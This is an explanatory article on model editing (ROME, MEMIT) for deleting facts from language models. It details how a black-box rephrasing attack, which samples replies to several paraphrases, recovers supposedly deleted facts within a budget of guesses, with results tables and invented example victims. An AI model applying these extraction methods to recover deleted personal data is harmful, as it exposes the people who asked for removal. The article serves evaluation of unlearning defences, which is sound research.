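# Recovering deleted or overwritten facts from edited language models with a limited number of guesses

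## What does it mean to delete or overwrite a fact in a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. As the model learns which words tend to follow which, it also learns facts. For example, it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". That fact has no separate entry that someone could delete, because it is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Model editing is a family of techniques that change a small part of those weights to change the model's answer to one question, ideally without affecting anything else.

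A deletion edit stops a language model from giving its original answer without teaching it another fact, while an overwriting edit replaces the original answer with a different one. Suppose a model completes "Ilse Marden lives in the city of" with "Leeds", and Ms Marden, a private person, wants that answer gone. She needs a deletion edit. Suppose the same model completes "The headquarters of Calder Optics is in" with "Vienna", although the firm has moved to Oslo. Calder Optics needs an overwriting edit. Asking the model once more is not enough to check either edit, because Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) found in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that the old answer often comes out when somebody asks many times and in many wordings.

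### Why edit, rather than retrain

Patil and colleagues note that developers may want to remove several kinds of content from a model, including memorised personal information, knowledge that could help someone do harm, and outdated facts. Developers also face legal pressure to remove content, and *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the European and Californian privacy statutes and the "right to be forgotten", under which a person can ask for their data to be deleted.

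The cleanest remedy would be to retrain the model without the offending text, and Li and colleagues treat this as the ideal that cheaper methods should approximate. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, and finding every relevant passage in the training data is also hard. Developers more often use human ratings of the finished model's replies to train it to refuse. Patil and colleagues object that a model that can describe how to make a bioweapon but refuses to do so still contains the knowledge, and that adversarial prompts can get round the refusal. The objection partly applies to editing too, because one common deletion edit only steers the model towards answering "I don't know" to a given question.

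Unlearning by fine-tuning is the method closest to editing. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, here on a "forget set" of examples. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, each training step makes the model worse at predicting these examples. This easily removes too much. When Li and colleagues used it to remove 40 facts from Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers dropped to zero, both for the forgotten facts and for those it should have kept. A variant that also trains on a "retain set" kept an overlap of 0.62 on the retained facts, but left 0.30 on the forgotten ones. Li and colleagues also describe unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal.

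### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after "Ilse Marden lives in the city of" the probabilities are 0.60 for "Leeds", 0.25 for "York", 0.10 for "Hull" and 0.05 for "Bath". The decoding method is the rule for picking one of these tokens.

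Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives "Leeds" every time. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) calls this method deterministic. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so about one reply in ten would be "Hull".

Two settings affect which token is drawn, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines both. Temperature rescales the raw scores, or logits, from which the model computes its probabilities. At temperature t, the probability of a token with score u is proportional to exp(u/t). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "Leeds" rises from 0.60 to about 0.83. At 2, it falls to about 0.43, while the probability of "Bath" rises from 0.05 to about 0.12. According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended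 Text Generation* (2021), a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding, and an infinite temperature is equivalent to drawing uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, instead excludes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the set. If p is 0.8, it keeps "Leeds" and "York", whose probabilities add up to 0.85, and rescales them to about 0.71 and 0.29. "Hull" and "Bath" can no longer be drawn.

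### How ROME and MEMIT write an edit

Model-editing researchers describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Calder Optics, has its headquarters in, Vienna). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the answer.

Most of the early experiments used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Current language models are stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which processes each token position separately. ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in the MLP of one layer. It treats W as a lookup table that receives a key, which is a vector representing the subject, and returns a value, which is a vector representing what the model recalls about that subject.

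To move Calder Optics to Oslo, ROME first needs the key. It feeds the model the name "Calder Optics" behind short random texts (fifty in the paper's main text, twenty in its implementation details), reads off the vector that reaches W at the last token of the name, and takes the average, k\*. Next comes the value. With all weights frozen, an optimiser searches for the vector v\* which, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes "Oslo" as probable as possible after "The headquarters of Calder Optics is in". A further term keeps the model's continuations of "Calder Optics is a" close to what they were, so that the firm does not turn into a university along the way. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

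$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here C is a statistical summary of the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The added term is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* returns exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

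The fraction measures how closely k resembles k\*, so the edit affects other inputs only in proportion to that resemblance. The key and the value also both come from particular prompts. Putting different text before the name changes the key somewhat, and if the text after the name differs, the model uses a value that was optimised on another sentence. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits also work in only one direction. After the edit, the prompt "An optics firm with its headquarters in Vienna is" may still lead the model to name Calder Optics.

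MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues built to insert thousands of facts at once, spreads the change over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J. It computes what the internal state at the last of these layers should be, then works upwards from the lowest, with each layer closing an equal share of the remaining gap. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME enforces the new fact strictly, as an equality, whereas MEMIT minimises a squared error that balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. MEMIT handles large numbers of edits far better. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, against 50.2% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. With only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over better to rephrased prompts, probably because its constraint is stricter.

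The success of such an edit is weak evidence that the original record is gone, because where a fact appears to be stored barely predicts where an edit will succeed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They estimated where the model stores each fact by scrambling the subject's name, then restoring the internal states of a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. After accounting for which layer was edited, these estimates explained only a further 0.1% of the variation in edit success.

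Both methods are old for this field but are still used. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT2-XL (2019) and Llama-2-7B (2023).

Deleting Ms Marden's city uses the same method with a different target. The optimiser lowers the probability of "Leeds", or raises that of an uninformative reply, instead of raising the probability of "Oslo". Patil and colleagues mostly used the single word "dummy" as the uninformative reply. The choice of target, called the editing objective, considerably affects what an attacker can recover.

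### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually test an edited model for three things. Efficacy is whether the edited prompt now gives "Oslo" after an overwrite, or no longer gives "Leeds" after a deletion. Generalisation is whether the edit also holds for paraphrases of the prompt, such as "Calder Optics is headquartered in". Locality, which many papers call specificity, is whether other facts stay the same. For example, the model should still place a different optics firm in Vienna if it did so before the edit.

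Most of the test material comes from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published with ROME, has 21,919 records, each of which specifies a false answer to replace a true one. One record changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other institutions in Ankara. The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of short questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned, along with one rephrasing and one unrelated question.

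On CounterFact, an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit from "Vienna" to "Oslo" would count as a full success even if it left "Oslo" at 0.45 and "Vienna" at 0.40. When ROME was used on GPT2-XL, the pass rate fell only from 100% on edited prompts to 96.4% on paraphrases, but the new answer's average lead over the old one fell from 97.9 percentage points to 62.7.

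Hase and colleagues proposed a finer measure, the Rewrite Score, which gives the change in probability as a share of the largest change possible. Write p for the probability before the edit and p\* for the probability after it, both on the edited prompt. Where the edit tries to raise the probability of a target, the score is

$$\frac{p^*(\text{target}) - p(\text{target})}{1 - p(\text{target})}$$

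If "Oslo" goes from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Where the edit tries to lower the probability of the original answer, Patil and colleagues use a simpler form:

$$1 - \frac{p^*(\text{answer})}{p(\text{answer})}$$

If the probability of "Leeds" falls from 0.60 to 0.006, the score is 0.99. A deletion edit that trains the model towards a stock reply is scored with the raising form, using the stock reply as the target. Either way, a score of 1 means that the edit changed the probability as much as possible on that one prompt, and scores near 1 are easy to get. ROME averaged 99% at its usual layer in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tried except the last.

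Patil and colleagues tested deletion only on facts that the model already knew. The correct answer had to be a single token, appear in the model's reply, and have a probability of at least 0.02. For GPT-J, this left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They used these harmless public facts in place of sensitive ones because it is easy to check whether a one-word answer appears.

### Measuring the damage

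An edit that wiped the whole model would get a perfect score for deleting Ms Marden's city, so every success score needs to be paired with a measure of damage. Patil and colleagues use two, each the change in accuracy after a single edit. Random Δ-Acc tests 100 other random facts from the same dataset and counts a reply as correct if it contains the true answer. Neighborhood Δ-Acc does the same for facts that share the edited fact's relation and true answer, which for Ms Marden means facts about other people who live in Leeds. It is available only for CounterFact, because zsRE has no such neighbours.

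Accuracy on neighbouring facts is more sensitive to editing than accuracy on random facts. When Patil and colleagues deleted CounterFact facts from GPT-J with ROME and the "dummy" target, accuracy changed by 3.76 points on neighbouring facts and by 0.54 points on random ones. This is expected from the ROME formula, which applies a larger share of the edit to subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact because their internal representations are close to that of the edited subject.

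## When does a fact count as recovered within a budget of guesses?

An edit can have a Rewrite Score of 0.99 and still leave "Leeds" among the few cities the model outputs when someone repeatedly asks where Ms Marden lives. Whether the deletion has failed depends on what that person can do with a short list. Security researchers settle such questions with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what access the attacker has, and what counts as success.

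In the threat model of Patil and colleagues, the attacker wants the answer A to a question Q. The attacker runs some procedure on the edited model to produce a set of candidate answers, C. The attack succeeds if A is anywhere in C, and the size of the set, B, is the attack budget. The attacker does not have to pick out the right candidate, and wrong candidates carry no penalty as long as the set stays within the budget.

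The threat model allows two levels of access. An attacker with black-box access can send prompts and receive randomly sampled replies, like a customer of a commercial model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, like anyone who downloads an openly released model, and can also read the model's internal states.

### Scoring an attack

To score an attack, Patil and colleagues repeat it on many facts and take the share of successes:

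$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(\mathcal{M}^*) = \frac{\text{number of facts } i \text{ for which } A_i \in C_i}{N}, \qquad |C_i| = B$$

N is the number of facts tested, A<sub>i</sub> is the original answer to question i, and C<sub>i</sub> is the set of candidate answers the attacker collected for it from the edited model, M\*. Each fact gets its own edit and its own attack, so the score estimates how likely an attacker is to recover a single deleted fact.

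Suppose that an attacker has collected five candidates for each of five invented facts and has listed them from most to least frequent.

| Edited prompt | Original answer | Candidates | Position of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marden lives in the city of | Leeds | York, Hull, Leeds, Bath, Ripon | 3 |
| The headquarters of Calder Optics is in | Vienna | Oslo, Vienna, Graz, Bergen, Linz | 2 |
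| Tomas Reyl plays the | cello | piano, violin, guitar, flute, drums | absent |
| Petra Voss writes her novels in | Czech | German, Polish, English, Slovak, Czech | 5 |
| Bertil Aune was born in | Malmö | Malmö, Lund, Oslo, Uppsala, Kalmar | 1 |

With a budget of three, the attacker keeps the first three candidates in each row. These include the original answers for Ms Marden, Calder Optics and Mr Aune, so AttackSuccess@3 is 3/5, or 60%. With a budget of one, only "Malmö" counts and the score is 20%. With a budget of five, it is 80%. Only the budget differs between these scores, so a success rate means little unless its budget is stated. The score also depends on the attack. A better attack might have found "cello" with five guesses, so a low score is only evidence that one particular attack failed.

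### Who can use more than one guess

Patil and colleagues justify the candidate set with three situations. In the first, which resembles guessing a password, the attacker does not know the answer but can check up to B guesses. If Ms Marden's bank asks for her home city as a security question and locks the account after three wrong answers, B is 3, and the attacker learns which city is right by getting into the account. If nothing limits the number of attempts, as with a stolen file the attacker can try to unlock at home, B could reasonably be in the thousands.

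In the second situation, which they call parallel pursuit, the attacker acts on every candidate at once. Their example is a harasser who writes to several email addresses that might be the victim's, without needing to know which is right. A sensible B depends on how much effort each action takes, so it might be hundreds for emails but only two or three for visits to a house. AttackSuccess@B does not count the harm to uninvolved people who may own the wrong addresses.

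The third "attacker" is the data owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to check that the deletion worked. Patil and colleagues imagine someone who has asked a developer to remove their work address from a model. If some method reliably produces a list of B addresses that includes the real one, that person may reasonably doubt that the developer has deleted it. A stranger with the same list could not tell at once which address was real.

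This third case is more a standard of proof than a description of harm, and neither a lockout nor a cost per attempt determines B. Instead, B should depend on how many answers are plausible. Patil and colleagues say that having a phone number appear among ten candidates is "hardly a guarantee of privacy". That is convincing because there are billions of possible phone numbers, so ten guesses are very unlikely to include the right one by luck. But if the deleted fact is the month of somebody's birth, ten different months picked at random include the right one 83% of the time. A regulator should therefore fix B before the test and compare the result with a guessing baseline, which is the success rate against a model that never learned the fact.

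Most of Patil and colleagues' results use B = 20, a budget they do not derive from any of these situations. A typical login page allows fewer than 20 attempts, so this budget fits parallel pursuit and the data owner's test better than password guessing.

### The case for a single guess

Earlier researchers often required the attacker to produce the right answer in one attempt, which amounts to setting B to 1. In the first version of their paper, Patil and colleagues called this "an overly strict standard". The standard is strict on the attacker, so it makes the model look safer. In the published version, they dropped the phrase and noted only that their own threat model does not limit the candidate set to one answer.

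Two of the works cited as one-shot treat guesses more carefully than that label suggests. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) attacked versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. In one of their attacks, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with a name blanked out. The attacker samples many continuations from the model and tries each name that appears in them in the gap. Only the name that makes the whole sentence most probable is submitted, so the attacker gets one guess, chosen from many candidates. In a different test, where the aim is to extract any personal details at all, the attacker may submit as many items as the training data contains.

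Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured how many guesses an attacker would need. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training text of a small model, then ranked all one billion nine-digit possibilities by the probability that the trained model gave them. The planted number came first. Without the model, an attacker would need about half a billion guesses on average. With it, an attacker who guesses in order of probability needs as many guesses as the number's rank, which here is one. Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score called exposure:

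$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. An attacker who guesses in this order succeeds within budget B exactly when the rank is B or lower. Exposure also picks up leaks that are too weak for any small budget. In another run, the exposure of a planted number was 8 after the model had gone through its training data three times. With a billion possibilities, this means a rank of about four million. AttackSuccess@20 would have been zero, even though the model had already reduced the attacker's work more than a hundredfold.

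Both groups also describe their attackers as black-box, but let them see the probability of each possible next token. These attackers are stronger than Patil and colleagues' black-box attacker, who sees only sampled replies. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.006, an attacker who sees probabilities can learn this from one query, while an attacker who sees only replies needs about 167 replies on average to see "Leeds" once.

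A single guess is the right standard when the attacker cannot check the answer and a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a list of twenty cities is of little use to someone who wants to publish the one where Ms Marden lives. Lukas and colleagues found a similar problem when they sampled increasing amounts of text from a model trained on court cases. The share of personal details they recovered from the training data rose to 23%, but the share of generated details that were real fell from 50% to 30%. They concluded that the larger sample reduced the attack's impact. A single guess is also less likely to succeed by luck. Carlini and colleagues point out that guessing a secret from a few dozen easily listed possibilities may be less concerning than revealing one from a vast number.

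A test with one guess understates the risk whenever the attacker can check several answers or act on them all. One of Patil and colleagues' white-box attacks recovered 18% of the facts deleted from GPT-J when allowed one candidate answer, and 38% when allowed twenty. *PII-Scope* (2024) similarly found that single-query tests significantly underestimate how much personal data a model leaks, and that attackers with modest query budgets could extract up to five times as many email addresses. Since some attackers can make more guesses than others, it is most useful to report success at several values of the guess budget B, including 1.

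### Queries, candidates and guesses

"Budget" can mean the number of queries an attacker sends, the number of distinct candidates they keep, or the number of guesses they can check or act on. Researchers do not use the word consistently. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, follows Patil and colleagues in defining the attack budget as the size of the candidate set. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), where the attacker tries to work out which questions a developer has made a model forget, the budget B is a limit on queries.

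Patil and colleagues' own definition is slightly blurred. Their rephrasing attack, which samples replies to several paraphrases of the edited prompt, has this candidate set:

$$C = \bigcup_{r=1}^{R}\{\hat{y}_s \sim P(y \mid x_r; \mathcal{M}^*)\}_{s=1}^{S}$$

R is the number of paraphrases, S is the number of replies sampled for each, and x<sub>r</sub> is one paraphrase. The paper gives the budget as |C| = RS, and for B = 20 it uses four paraphrases with five replies each. But C is a union of sets, so it contains each answer only once, and 20 queries yield fewer than 20 candidates whenever the model repeats an answer.

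Suppose that the twenty replies about Ms Marden are "York" nine times, "Hull" five times, "Leeds" three times, "Bath" twice and "Ripon" once. The attacker has sent twenty queries but has only five candidates, and has to drop two of them if the bank allows three attempts. When replies repeat like this, an attacker needs fewer guesses than the reported budget suggests. The white-box attacks can also produce repeated candidates, because they combine the most probable tokens from several layers and the same token can appear in more than one layer.

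An attacker with three guesses need not stop after three queries. Suppose the deleted answer is "Leeds", and the model answers "York" with probability 0.45, "Hull" with 0.25, "Leeds" with 0.15, "Bath" with 0.10 and "Ripon" with 0.05. The chance that three replies include "Leeds" is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. If the attacker instead asks 1,000 times and guesses the three most frequent answers, "Leeds" will appear about 150 times and "Bath" about 100. That gap is roughly three times its standard deviation, so the three guesses will almost always include "Leeds".

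The extra queries cost little when an attacker wants a single fact. Lukas and colleagues argued in 2023 that providers' prices, then between $0.40 and $60 per million tokens, limit how often an attacker can query a model. But at 30 tokens per query, 1,000 queries would have cost at most $1.80.

Keeping only the most frequent answers does not always help. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.01 and ten other cities are more likely, 1,000 replies will include it about ten times, but it will probably not be among the top three. The attacker then needs a larger candidate set, or a paraphrase that makes "Leeds" more likely.

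Researchers should therefore state the limits separately. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which compares methods for removing knowledge from models that handle both images and text, does much of this. It reports the access level, query budget, number of restarts and success rate for each variant of an attack, and does not pool results from different threat models.

### What the defender is trying to achieve

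The defender wants low attack success with little damage to the model's other knowledge. Patil and colleagues write this goal as:

$$\underset{\mathcal{M}^*}{\arg\min}\;\; \text{AttackSuccess@}B(\mathcal{M}^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(\mathcal{M}^*, \mathcal{M})$$

Here M is the model before the edit and M\* is the model after it. The defender looks for the M\* with the smallest total. The weight λ sets how much a point of damage matters compared with a point of attack success. If λ is zero, damage does not matter and no model scores better than a wiped one. If λ is very large, the best choice is to leave the model unedited.

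Suppose one edit leaves attack success at 0.30 and lowers accuracy on other facts by 0.01, while a more aggressive edit leaves attack success at 0.10 and lowers accuracy by 0.05. With λ at 2, the totals are 0.32 and 0.20, so the aggressive edit is better. With λ at 10, they are 0.40 and 0.60, so the gentler edit is better. The totals are equal when λ is 5. A low λ is easy to defend if Ms Marden is hiding from a stalker, while a higher one makes sense for Calder Optics, whose old address is just out of date.

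Patil and colleagues report attack success and damage separately rather than directly optimising or reporting this sum. They argue that λ has to be chosen for each use, by weighing the risk of a successful attack against the loss of model accuracy, so they leave readers to apply their own weights. However, the separate results often do not give a single ranking of edits. One edit is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one of them, and even then only for the attack and the value of B tested. The damage figures also describe one edit at a time, so a developer who wants to delete thousands of facts would have to measure the combined damage separately.

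## How does the rephrasing attack work, and how much does it recover?

The rephrasing attack samples replies to several paraphrases of the edited prompt and pools them as guesses, so it needs only black-box access. Patil and colleagues designed it to exploit a known weakness of model editing, which is that an edit carries over to most but not all other wordings of the edited prompt. In their main experiment, the attack recovered 29.0% of the facts deleted from GPT-J with ROME, using a budget of 20 guesses. Their abstract gives 38% for white-box and black-box attacks together, but that figure comes from a white-box attack.

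### Writing the paraphrases

Patil and colleagues generated the paraphrases with Dipper, a language model with 11 billion weights. Krishna, Song and colleagues had built Dipper to reword machine-written text so that detection software would no longer flag it (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from foreign novels with more than one English translation. Two translations of the same paragraph have the same content in different words, so each pair is an example of a paraphrase.

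Dipper has two controls. Lexical diversity sets how many words it changes (a value of 20 changes roughly a fifth), and order diversity sets how much it rearranges the words. Patil and colleagues used values of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each control, along with three top-p settings, which allows 48 combinations per fact.

Patil and colleagues gave Dipper the whole statement, including the answer. For one of their example prompts, "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", with the answer "Spain", Dipper would receive the full sentence and return reworded versions. The researchers kept only the versions that still ended in "Spain", then cut off that word to get a new prompt, such as "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of".

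The new prompt also allows fewer kinds of answer than the old one. A model can reasonably continue "is in" with a country, a city, a district or the word "the", but little other than a country's name fits after "the country of". A paraphrase can therefore help the attacker both by avoiding the effect of the edit and by making clear what kind of answer is wanted.

### From paraphrases to candidates

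The attacker next sends each paraphrase to the edited model and samples replies. Patil and colleagues split the 20 queries into four paraphrases with five replies each because this split worked best on 100 facts set aside for tuning. They also tried one paraphrase with twenty replies, two with ten, and five with four. The paper's list prints two of the combinations twice, possibly by mistake, so it is unclear whether they also tried ten or twenty paraphrases.

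Suppose that a developer has deleted the fact that Tomas Reyl plays the cello by training the model to complete "Tomas Reyl plays the" with "dummy". An attacker might then collect these replies:

| Paraphrase | Five sampled replies |
|---|---|
| Tomas Reyl is a player of the | dummy, dummy, piano, dummy, dummy |
| The instrument that Tomas Reyl plays is the | dummy, violin, dummy, cello, violin |
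| On stage, Tomas Reyl performs on the | dummy, piano, main, dummy, street |
| Tomas Reyl's instrument is the | violin, dummy, cello, piano, flute |

The candidate set contains "dummy", "piano", "violin", "cello", "flute", "main" and "street". It includes "cello", so the attack succeeds. Anyone who knows the answer is an instrument can narrow these seven candidates to four.

The first paraphrase in the table barely leaks, while the fourth almost never produces "dummy". ROME's design helps explain why paraphrases can behave so differently. Meng and colleagues designed it to optimise the new value only for the words that follow the subject's name in the edited prompt. In the Madrid example, the name comes first in both wordings. A token's internal state doesn't depend on the tokens after it, so the edited layer produces the same output at the end of the name in both cases. That output was optimised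 to lead to "dummy" after "is in", but not after "is located in the country of".

### How Patil and colleagues tested it

The main experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, and the 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts that met Patil and colleagues' conditions. Among prompts with single-token answers, GPT-J correctly answered 34% of those from CounterFact and 25% of those from zsRE before any editing.

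ROME changed layer 6 of GPT-J, while MEMIT spread its change over layers 5 to 7. For comparison, Patil and colleagues also used constrained fine-tuning, which trains the weight matrix that ROME edits but limits how much each weight can change. They repeated parts of the experiment on Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL. Their code release, *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), uses the same four paraphrases and five replies and limits each model to 700 facts.

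All results below are for the standard deletion edit towards "dummy". The last column gives the change in accuracy on neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Editing method | Recovered at B = 20 | Rewrite Score | Damage to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 29.0% | 99.6% | 3.8 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 49.3% | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Constrained fine-tuning | 61.7% | 97.5% | 5.6 |
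| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 13.0% | 99.8% | n/a |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 29.3% | 91.3% | n/a |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 56.1% | 74.6% | 15.2 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 5.6% | 99.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 50.4% | 99.95% | 0.5 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | Constrained fine-tuning | 59.1% | 99.7% | 1.5 |

### What the attack recovered from GPT-J

With ROME, the attack recovered about 170 of the 587 CounterFact facts. With a sample this size, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, so the gap between ROME and MEMIT is far too large to be due to chance in which facts Patil and colleagues tested.

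Most of the 29.0% must come from the change of wording, because repeating the edited prompt would recover far fewer facts. A Rewrite Score of 99.6% means that the model gives "dummy" an average probability of about 0.996 when it receives the exact prompt that the developer edited. Twenty replies to that prompt would contain an average of 0.08 replies other than "dummy". At most about 8% of the facts would therefore yield even one such reply, and many of those replies would be wrong.

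The choice of empty reply made a small difference. When Patil and colleagues trained GPT-J towards "I don't know" instead of "dummy", again with ROME on CounterFact, the attack recovered 32.8% of the facts and the Rewrite Score was 98.7%.

Recovery was much lower on zsRE, at 13.0% with ROME and 29.3% with MEMIT. Patil and colleagues do not explain the gap. CounterFact uses unfinished statements as prompts while zsRE uses questions, and the datasets cover different kinds of fact. Either difference could make paraphrases less effective on zsRE or its answers harder to guess by chance.

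To judge how much the edit achieved, we also need to know how often the attack would succeed without it. Two of Patil and colleagues' runs show this, although they did not set out to measure it. These runs combined constrained fine-tuning with other editing objectives, and the edit had practically no effect, with Rewrite Scores of 0.17% and 0.00%. Accuracy on other facts also barely changed. The attack recovered 75.8% of the CounterFact facts in both runs.

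The attack's recovery rate on unedited GPT-J, about 76%, is a rough ceiling for its success after an edit. ROME removed a good deal, lowering recovery to 29%, while MEMIT lowered it only to 49%. The attack therefore still recovered 38% of what it could have found without the edit when ROME was used, and 65% when MEMIT was used.

The ceiling also shows that this attack is fairly weak. GPT-J had answered all of these questions correctly in their original wording, yet four paraphrases and twenty replies did not produce nearly a quarter of the answers, so an answer absent from the candidate set may still be in the model. Some paraphrases probably changed the meaning or led the model to continue with a word like "the". Krishna and colleagues found that Dipper preserved meaning well, but they tested it on passages of around 300 tokens, whereas these prompts are a single short line.

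### How success levels off

Patil and colleagues also varied the budget by changing the number of paraphrases and the number of replies to each. Success rose with the budget at first, then appeared to level off after about 20 candidates. On GPT2-XL, with a different editing objective, it levelled off after about 10.

There are two likely reasons. First, the budget counts repeated replies, so each additional query is less likely to add a new candidate. In the invented example about Mr Reyl, nine of the twenty replies were "dummy". Second, new paraphrases come from the same generator and the same sentence, so they increasingly resemble the ones the attacker has already used.

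The plot for GPT-J covers budgets only up to about 30, and an attacker can easily send far more queries than that. The levelling off between 20 and 30 replies should therefore give a developer little reassurance about what a thousand would produce, especially if the attacker also used a different paraphraser or wrote some of the prompts by hand.

### Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL

With the same editing method and the same target reply, recovery ranged from 5.6% on GPT2-XL to 56.1% on Llama-2-7B.

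Much of the Llama-2 result may reflect a poor edit. Patil and colleagues had to change several of ROME's settings to get a reasonable result on this model, and they reported in the first version of their paper that ROME was still less effective than on GPT-J. The Rewrite Score was only 74.6%, so on average about five of every twenty replies to the edited prompt would be something other than "dummy". The edit also changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 15.2 points, four times as much as on GPT-J.

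A weak edit explains only part of the attack's success. A different objective, which directly lowered the probability of the original answer, raised the Rewrite Score on Llama-2 to 98.5%, but the attack still recovered 51.4% of the facts.

The low figure for GPT2-XL looks like a real success for ROME. It can't be explained by paraphrases rarely drawing facts out of such a small model, because the same attack recovered 50.4% of the facts from GPT2-XL after a MEMIT edit and 59.1% after constrained fine-tuning. ROME suppressed nearly all of the answers that paraphrases could otherwise bring out.

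### Why ROME and MEMIT differ

The rephrasing attack recovered more after MEMIT edits than after ROME edits in all three direct comparisons. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may leave the model more vulnerable, or that MEMIT may have applied weaker edits. In support of the second explanation, they note that MEMIT had a better Rewrite Score than ROME and did less damage to other facts.

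The damage figures fit this account. On GPT-J, MEMIT changed accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts by 1.0 points, against 3.8 for ROME, as one would expect from a gentler edit. The Rewrite Scores fit less well, since MEMIT scored 87.5% on GPT-J against 99.6% for ROME, which is worse performance but also suggests a weaker edit. At 87.5%, about one in eight replies to the edited prompt itself would be something other than "dummy", so an attacker might not need a paraphrase.

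On GPT2-XL, this explanation fails if strength means the effect on the edited prompt. MEMIT had a Rewrite Score of 99.95%, slightly higher than ROME's, but the attack recovered nine times as many facts after MEMIT edits as after ROME edits. Both methods suppressed the answer almost completely on the edited prompt, so they must have differed in how far the effect extended to other wordings, which the Rewrite Score does not measure.

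Spreading the edit over several layers does not fully explain the difference either. Constrained fine-tuning changes a single layer, as ROME does, yet it left more to recover than MEMIT on both GPT-J and GPT2-XL. ROME's stricter constraint may explain the difference better. If MEMIT's compromise between the new fact and the old ones is just enough to produce "dummy" on the edited prompt, it could easily fail on a paraphrase.

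A fairer comparison would adjust MEMIT until it damaged neighbouring facts as much as ROME, then attack both models again, but Patil and colleagues do not report one. They did find, with another editing objective, that more aggressive edits lowered the attack's success but greatly increased the damage. Some of ROME's advantage may therefore come from damaging neighbouring facts more, although constrained fine-tuning damaged them even more on GPT-J and leaked twice as much as ROME.

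### Limits of the experiments

The most serious limitation is that Patil and colleagues used the answer to make the paraphrases. They included it in the text they gave Dipper, and they discarded every paraphrase that did not end with it. An attacker who does not know where Ms Marden lives could do neither. The procedure favours prompts that lead naturally to the right answer, and it may also introduce hints about the answer into the wording. For instance, Dipper might add "the country of" because its input contains "Spain". A more specific hint could also remain, because the filter that Patil and colleagues describe checks only the last word.

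This matters less when the person testing the model is the data owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer. A real attacker could easily substitute another plausible answer. To find out which instrument Mr Reyl plays, they could give Dipper the sentence "Tomas Reyl plays the piano", keep the versions that end in "piano", and cut off the last word. The resulting prompts would probably be much like those made with "cello". But Patil and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the 29.0% would remain.

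Another limitation is that every answer was a single token. Phone numbers, street addresses and many names take several tokens, and a sampled reply must match all of them, so these results do not directly apply to that kind of personal data.

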